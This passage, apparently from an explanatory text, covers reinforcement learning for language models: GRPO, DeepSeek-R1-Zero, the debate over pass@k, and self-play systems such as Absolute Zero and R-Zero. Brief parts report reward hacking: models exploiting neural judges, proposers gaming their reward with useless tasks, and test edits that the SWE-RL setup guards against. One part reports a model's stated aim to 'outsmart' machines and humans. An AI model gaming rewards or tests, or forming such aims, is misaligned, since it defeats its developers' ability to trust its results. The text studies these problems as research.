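The mean here is 0.25. Two scores lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or 0.433. Each pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the network to make the two passing attempts more probable and the six failures less probable.

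A successful attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If a share p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of sixteen, a single pass gets +3.87, while each of fifteen passes gets +0.26.

GRPO also limits how far one group of attempts can move the network. The quantity it maximises, averaged over the attempts, is

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

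where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the current network divided by its probability under the network that wrote it. If ε is 0.2, a successful attempt stops adding to the total once it has become 20% more probable. The last term is a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO avoids that computation by comparing attempts with each other, but it gives every word fragment in an attempt the same advantage. If a model follows a wrong idea for two pages, notices the mistake and still reaches the correct answer, training makes both the wrong idea and the recovery more likely. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, supplied a separate target for every position.

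### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers typically add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such a group provides no signal for favoring one attempt over another, even though the developer has spent computation generating all eight.

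How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts. The figures below are for sixteen independent attempts per task.

| Pass rate on the task | Chance that the group teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

The developer therefore needs tasks that the model can sometimes do, and has to replace them as the model improves. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but a fixed collection of mathematics problems does not, which is one reason to have systems set their own tasks.

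### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a test of how far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could go without examples of reasoning to imitate. Developers had usually trained a model on worked solutions first. DeepSeek skipped that stage for a model called R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned from text but had not yet been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a short prompt to instruct it to write its reasoning before its answer. Fixed rules computed the reward, which had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

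At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 word fragments long for the first 8,200 steps and twice that afterwards. Performance jumped when the limit rose.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point it started using the word "wait" much more, often when going back over an earlier step. DeepSeek gave the model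 no examples of these behaviors during reinforcement learning and did not directly reward them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek built the more polished R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance. The drop was small, but it fits Silver and Sutton's suggestion that the most effective reasoning for a machine need not resemble human language.

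The phrase "without human-written reasoning" applies only to the reinforcement learning. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. A person reading one fragment per second would need about 15,000 lifetimes of thirty years to read them all. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other AI systems. DeepSeek credits this training data with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

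Another result in the same paper suggests that the base model already had much of the mathematical ability it needed. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning, scored 59.0% on AIME. That is most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's final score, with far too few examples to teach a model much new mathematics.

### Why AlphaZero could start from random play

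AlphaZero's random start would not work for R1-Zero, because a language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. In Go, one of two random players still wins, so even the worst games supply both successes and failures to compare.

A language model with random parameters picks word fragments at random. If it picks from 100,000 fragments and a correct answer requires a particular sequence of five, its chance of producing that sequence at a given place is 1 in 10²⁵. Every attempt in every group would fail, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. DeepSeek's base model, by contrast, would average two or three correct answers in sixteen attempts at problems of AIME difficulty.

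Human text therefore brought R1-Zero to the point where it sometimes succeeded, as the structure of the game did for AlphaZero. A long enough sequence of easier tasks might do the same in principle, but R1-Zero is no evidence of that. It does show that a model with a good start can improve a great deal without anyone demonstrating how to reason.

### New ability or better odds

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems that were beyond it before, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The difference matters for the fourth premise, that self-generated experience can take skill past the human level. If reinforcement learning only makes good use of what a base model learned from people, human text limits how far it can go.

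Yue and colleagues tried to test whether training adds new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 2% pass rate on a problem is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model however many attempts both get.

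They found the opposite. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another comparison, the trained model began nearly 30% ahead but eventually fell behind. Models also tended to solve fewer problems within 256 attempts as training went on.

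A made-up case with two problems shows how both results can hold at once.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Pass rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

A model trained with GRPO might lose the ability to solve problem B as it learns from problem A. At B's 2% pass rate, 72% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no success and so provide no training signal. Almost every group for A contains successes, and each one adjusts the same network. If the approach that works on A fails on B, these updates can make the model less likely to use the approach that used to work on B.

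Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions, and found that the base models could plausibly have written them. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. They conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied stayed within the limits of the base model, and they call for longer training and better exploration to get past those limits.

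### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. They periodically replaced the reference copy in the drift penalty so that the penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. They report that the trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of k, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. This result is consistent with the measurements of Yue and colleagues, who had named longer training as a possible remedy, but it is evidence against treating those measurements as a general limit.

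Another reply is that a base model might look capable at large k because it sometimes reaches the right answer by luck, even when its reasoning is nonsense. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, with another language model judging the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k.

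Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved. On AIME they found one for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but a person's reading is probably more trustworthy than a language model's. The programming results are also useful evidence, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

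The dispute continued into 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that training a model on tasks in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take it beyond its base model. The table of wasted groups shows why order might matter. When a task has a pass rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from 98% of groups. If practice on easier tasks first raised the pass rate to 10%, the model would learn something from four groups in five.

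### What many attempts can and cannot show

Solving a problem within k attempts shows that a model can solve it, but a model that fails might still succeed with more attempts. For example, a model with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in 1,024 attempts. If training raised that rate to 50%, a researcher who had given the original model 1,024 attempts would probably call the ability new, and one who had given it a million would say the model already had it.

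If the number of attempts is unlimited, the distinction between gaining a new ability and bringing out an existing one disappears. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random word fragments would eventually spell out any correct solution, and they rest their argument on the fact that base models succeed within practical numbers of attempts. AlphaZero's random starting network could likewise have played a perfect game of Go by luck, but nobody would say that self-play merely brought out an ability it already had. The distinction is better treated as a matter of degree, measured by how many attempts a success takes before and after training.

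For long tasks, better odds can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. This makes the full proof practical to obtain, even though the model could already do each step. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that a model solves in one go, so their results tell us less about long tasks.

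Pass@k also overstates how useful a base model is. Someone with 256 different answers and no way to tell which is right has not solved the problem, so without a checker, only the model's reliability on a single attempt is useful. When a checker exists, trying many times can replace training, but it takes extra compute for every new problem.

After reinforcement learning, the open models that Yue and colleagues tested were mainly more reliable at tasks their base models could already do, and some could solve a narrower range of tasks. Longer and more varied training appears to extend that range, at least in small models and on some kinds of task. Neither finding rules out superhuman results, which may require only greater reliability over enough steps.

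### How performance grows with compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a pattern in language models comparable to the steady gains that Jones found in Hex. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

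Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It would then score 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The increase from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours would add 16 percentage points, and the next tenfold increase only about 3.

Khatri and colleagues tested whether such a curve, fitted to the early part of a long run, could predict the rest. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its performance closely followed the extrapolation. Scores on AIME, which was not part of the training distribution, also rose steadily. Developers can therefore compare training methods in short runs and roughly estimate how they will do in long ones.

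A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any such curve must eventually flatten. But runs can flatten well below 100%, at a level that depends on the model and on how the developer trains it. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison excludes the extra compute used to train the larger model on text.

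This qualifies the first premise much as the Hex results did, because beyond a certain point more attempts at the same kind of task add very little. To improve the model further, the developer needs a better base model, a better training method or different tasks. The dispute about new ability also remains open, since a model could approach its ceiling just by becoming reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

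*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to use a given amount of compute for generating attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. The larger group takes four times as much compute, which the developer could instead use to try four different tasks with 16 attempts each.

### Open mathematics problems in 2026

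R1-Zero was trained and tested on problems with known answers. By 2026, AI developers were also claiming that their models had solved problems no person had solved. Such results bear more directly on the fourth premise, because there was no existing answer for the model to copy.

The research institute Epoch AI set up a controlled test of this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 652 of which were open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and significant. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a proof assistant, with one attempt, 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300 per problem.

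A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and its total rose to 5. It solved two of the five every time it tried them, and the other three in a third to a half of its attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. The five solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 per successful attempt, but all the attempts together used more than $220,000 of compute.

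These scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An earlier OpenAI model's 18-page proof settled an Erdős problem about distances between points. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the Lean library did not yet contain.

OpenAI published a far larger set of results on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI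 releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, whereas OpenAI had used many agents for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier.

The amount of checking behind these claims varies a great deal.

| Results | Number claimed | Share with a complete Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scored run of Astra | 2 of 68 problems | All |
| Epoch AI's runs of Astra taken together | 5 of 68 problems | All |
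| OpenAI's October release | 372 groups of results | About 42% |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error, so most of the manuscripts, which have not been formalised, deserve less confidence. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

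A complete Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. If that statement leaves out a condition of the original problem, a valid proof may not solve the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Epoch AI's test reduces this risk by fixing the statements in advance. Most came from an existing public collection, and Bloom reviewed the rest, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release.

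Correct results also vary in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The success rate is harder to judge than the number of results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 groups would be about 9%, but the company published only what it considered significant. It also has not released the problems the model failed to solve, so mathematicians can't tell whether the solved ones share some feature that made them easier.

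One of Astra's results from August 2026 suggests that a model can solve an open problem while relying heavily on ideas already in the human literature. Scientific American found that the result's main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians often make progress by combining known ideas too.

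### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

The public record doesn't establish that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produced these results, although mathematics suits the method well. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October release, and Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. These materials would not show what tasks the model trained on, how OpenAI scored them or how much computation the training took.

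OpenAI's researchers have described an earlier model, built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, only in general terms. They told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour and discourage bad, and had let the model think for hours instead of minutes. Longer thinking alone gave surprising gains, so even for this model it is uncertain how much the training contributed.

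In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The statement could mean that the training included attempts at open problems, or only that OpenAI tested the model during training. Outsiders also cannot run Yue and colleagues' comparison, because they have access to neither the trained model nor its base model.

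Even the origin of the problems is unclear. Several mathematicians thought some of the questions in the October release were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have come up with them. Infobae reports that they suspect the model posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

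## Systems that set their own practice tasks

A model that keeps improving outgrows any fixed collection of problems. A developer can pay people to write more, or have the model write its own problems, aimed at what it cannot yet do reliably, as the second premise requires. Researchers call the role that writes tasks the proposer or challenger and the role that attempts them the solver, and one network can play both.

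### Why difficulty matters

When a task is scored pass or fail, a system can learn from it only if some attempts pass and others fail. If the pass rate is p, the chance that two random attempts give a success to compare with a failure is 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of the score. That chance is 50% at a pass rate of 50%, 18% at 10%, and about 2% at 1% or 99%.

This doesn't settle which difficulty is best, since the solver might learn more from one success on a hard task than from one on an easier task. Two systems reward their proposers differently. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that pass, but gives nothing if all or none pass. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is here the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer.

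| Value of s | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer in Absolute Zero gets its highest average reward from tasks with a pass rate of about 26%. Absolute Zero's reward formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but the proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails, which happens 92% of the time for a task with a true pass rate of 1%. The average reward at a true pass rate of p is therefore 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use a rescaled version of the same reward and put the best target at around 20%. The average reward changes little between 20% and 26%.

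### Puzzles made from a programming language

In Absolute Zero, a single language model writes a short program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The interpreter supplies the correct answer, so the model can set a puzzle that it cannot solve.

Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, the input is [5, 2, 9] and the output is 5. The system can hide the output and ask the solver to predict it. It can also hide the input and ask for any list that produces 5, so [5, 1, 8] would be correct too. In a third kind of task, the solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the other half. The system discards programs that crash, use modules that could damage the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. Its prompts also include a few earlier tasks and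 an instruction to write something different.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to such task data. The main experiments started from two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each, which had already learned from large amounts of text and code. People had also designed the programming language, the three kinds of puzzle and the prompts.

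The version that started from a coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues report that their Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of this size, which was trained on problems selected by people. But that Absolute Zero model started from the coding version of Qwen, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. When both started from the general version, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. On a Llama model, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points and a method with curated problems added 4.5. Training on self-set puzzles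 therefore came close to training on human-selected problems, and whether it did better depended on the starting model.

The Llama version also produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages are weak evidence that the model has a lasting goal, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee a system like this, even if they don't supply its tasks.

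### Bugs in real software

Wei and colleagues doubt that a model can learn much more about software from an interpreter alone. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python but not what real codebases contain. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, gives the model real software projects to break and repair.

In the bug-writing role, the model explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It might then delete the code that reads dates from a file, check that some tests now fail, and remove those tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the failure.

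In the repair role, the same model gets the broken project and the removed tests, which specify what the code should do. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Before scoring, the system restores the original test files, so the model gains nothing by editing them. The system also erases the project's change history, where the model could have looked up the missing code. A failed repair can become the starting point for another task, because it often contains the kind of mistake programmers make.

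Training started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. People had written the projects, their tests and their change histories, and had installed the software the projects needed to run, but they did not supply bug descriptions or commands for running the tests.

After 150 training steps, the model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a comparison model that trained on the same projects with human-written bug descriptions and ready-made tests. Both benchmarks describe the problems in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did, so the gain does not come from practising the test format. However, the evidence comes from only one starting model, and Wei and colleagues put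 the noise in such comparisons at about 2%.

### Variants of a hard theorem

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, needed a large supply of statements to prove, because mathematics has no starting point like Go's empty board, from which play leads to every other position. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million statements in Lean, with many versions of each problem.

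AlphaProof's translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of International Mathematical Olympiad problems on its first try. These errors mattered less for training because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem. For example, if a translation leaves out the condition that a number is odd, the theorem may become false, but AlphaProof can try to disprove it, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof.

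AlphaProof's scheduler decides which statements to attempt. It gives priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof has solved on some attempts but not others, and lowers the priority of those with the same result every time. After failures, it allows a longer search. AlphaProof adjusts difficulty mainly by choosing from existing tasks, whereas Absolute Zero writes new ones on demand.

For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof creates hundreds of thousands of variants. Some are simpler or more general, and others isolate a possible intermediate step. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original. This gives it practice on a particular subject as well as at a suitable difficulty.

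AlphaProof used much more human material than Absolute Zero. Its 3-billion-parameter network learned first from about 300 billion word fragments of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Steps from human proofs also made up 10% of its training examples during reinforcement learning. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start training the translator, and people wrote the million problems that the translator turned into 80 million statements.

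The results below are for past IMO problems and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU-day is one day's use of one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
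| 500 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems after practicing on variants of each for two to three days. Hubert and colleagues argue that such practice often solves problems that more search would not. But in their results table, each tenfold increase in computation raised the solve rate on IMO problems by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether it went to search or to variants, so the table supports their claim less than it seems to. Search alone might have levelled off at the larger budgets, but the table includes no search-only run of that size.

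### How much the aiming adds

A fairer test of the second premise keeps the self-set tasks but removes the training that adapts those tasks to the solver. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test for Absolute Zero, and Huang and colleagues ran one for R-Zero, which writes mathematics questions and uses no interpreter.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. The solver trains only on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. People supply no questions or answers, although they wrote the text the base model learned from.

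The table gives average benchmark scores, which for R-Zero cover mathematics only.

| System and starting model | Before training | With an untrained proposer | With a trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

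Training the proposer accounts for a fifth of Absolute Zero's gain and between a third and three-quarters of R-Zero's. It adds between 1.4 and 4.9 points. In Self-play SWE-RL, including the solver's pass rate in the bug-writer's reward made little difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what made a bug hard. They add that a bug of the wrong difficulty wastes computation but doesn't harm the solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses the task-writing model without training it.

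Variety in the practice tasks seems to matter at least as much as training the task proposer. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, the average score fell by 3.0 points, about twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained. R-Zero lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch, and removing that penalty lowered its mathematics score by 3.3 points. Self-play SWE-RL also did worse when the solver practised on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs instead of new ones. These are mostly single comparisons on small models, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight.

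### How the loop can stall

Without specific instructions, a proposer may generate trivial tasks. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to insert bugs, it tended to change a single line, for example by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The solver learned little from repairing such bugs. Training improved when the researchers told the model to remove whole sections of code, and it worked best when they also mixed in bugs from the project's history.

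The opposite failure is a task that is hard for no useful reason. If a proposer writes a test that passes at random one time in five, no repair can raise the pass rate above 20%. The proposer then gets close to its maximum reward indefinitely while the solver learns nothing. Banning random tests would not be enough, because a test could compute an equally arbitrary result from the text of the solver's code. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical weakness of the reward and don't report that their model produced such tests.

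A proposer can also stall progress with valid tasks. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer can set any difficulty by changing the length of the numbers. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 138-step calculation on about a quarter of its attempts. If practice raises its accuracy to 99.5% per step, the proposer can restore that pass rate by setting a 277-step calculation. Every task is new and suitably difficult, but the solver practises only multiplication.

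A proposer can maximize its reward without writing useful tasks, because the reward measures only how often the solver succeeds. This differs from Go and other two-player games with a winner and a loser, where a player that fully exploits the rules plays the game well.

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues found that all the models they tested got worse at mathematics after enough rounds of training. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round of 15 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then declined, so its score of 49.9 in the table comes from around its peak.

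R-Zero's labels probably contribute to this. Its reward is highest when the solver's answers split evenly, which can happen because a question is hard or because it is ambiguous. The majority answer, which serves as the label, is also less reliable when the majority is small. Discarding questions with too little or too much agreement helps. The 4-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score rose from 26.3 before training to 31.2 with the full method, but only to 26.7 without this step.

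Some loops improve for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that interpret images, using images and tasks that the system generates itself. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds. Average accuracy reached 56.6% after two more rounds, with no sign of levelling off, though this average may cover a different set of tests. Five rounds are too few to show that a loop can keep improving indefinitely.

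### Grounding and guiding the proposer

Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real material, such as code or documents. A proposer that works from a new document each time is less likely to repeat itself, and the document contains facts that the model may not have learned. Wei and colleagues cite SPICE, which creates its own tasks from a collection of documents, as having outperformed methods without such material.

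*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine for the same purpose. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps, and the solver learns to answer them. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write harder ones. People don't write the questions or answers, but they wrote much of what the search engine finds.

Specialised software can also check the tasks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, which practises turning worded problems, such as planning the cheapest set of deliveries, into a form that optimisation software can solve. It averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, close to the best earlier methods, without expert-written training examples. The design of the solver's reward mattered a great deal. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the average was 68.0%, slightly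 below the 69.1% it reached with no solver training. A version trained further on a small amount of human data did better than OPT-Zero alone.

Another remedy is to restrict how far the proposer can change. Wei and colleagues suggest letting it learn to write valid tasks of roughly the right difficulty while keeping it close to its original instructions, so that it never arrives at the multiplication strategy. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a little human guidance to a loop based on R-Zero's code. During training, the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time the challenger supplies new questions, so the challenger keeps making the tasks harder. Only tests on outside problems can show whether the tasks also become more useful.

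Wei and colleagues do not expect extensive self-play to improve a model's communication with people unless the training stays grounded in current human language. They use the example of the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Accepting any positive offer maximises the money received, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair. Two copies of a model that practised only with each other could develop a way of playing, or even a private language, that works badly with people.

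### Unlimited tasks and useful tasks

A program can write new multiplication problems forever, but an unlimited supply of useful tasks is harder to establish. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its 80 million statements, so even a collection of that size can lose most of its value for training. Creating the statements took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof spent learning from them. To show that self-set tasks are still useful, a developer has to keep adding them and find that scores on outside problems keep rising. Scores have kept rising for a few rounds or a few hundred training steps in the loops described here, and for longer in AlphaProof, with the help of a million human problems.

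"Targeted" also means less in practice than the second premise suggests. These systems can aim at a level of difficulty within a field people have chosen, and AlphaProof can aim at a problem people give it. Finding and fixing a weak area is harder. After practice on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator that supplied its tasks was also worst at combinatorics, translating 33.3% of those problems correctly, compared with 81.3% in algebra. Combinatorics may be harder to formalise and prove, but the system's supply of practice tasks was least reliable in the subject where it most needed to improve.

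## How a system can learn more than its data contained

AlphaZero surpassed every human player without studying any human games. A basic theorem of information theory seems to rule this out, because a system that trains on its own output only reprocesses information it already had. If the theorem did rule this out, the fourth premise, that self-generated experience can take skill past the human level, would be false.

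### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let W be a fact about the world, X some data about W, and Y anything that a person or machine computes from X alone. The theorem, called the data processing inequality, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a language model wrote a thousand articles based on the report alone, together they would carry no more information about the toss than the report does.

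AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a training procedure, both short enough to print on a few pages. Training produced a network holding megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. The random numbers that varied its games contain nothing about good play, so it is hard to see where that information came from.

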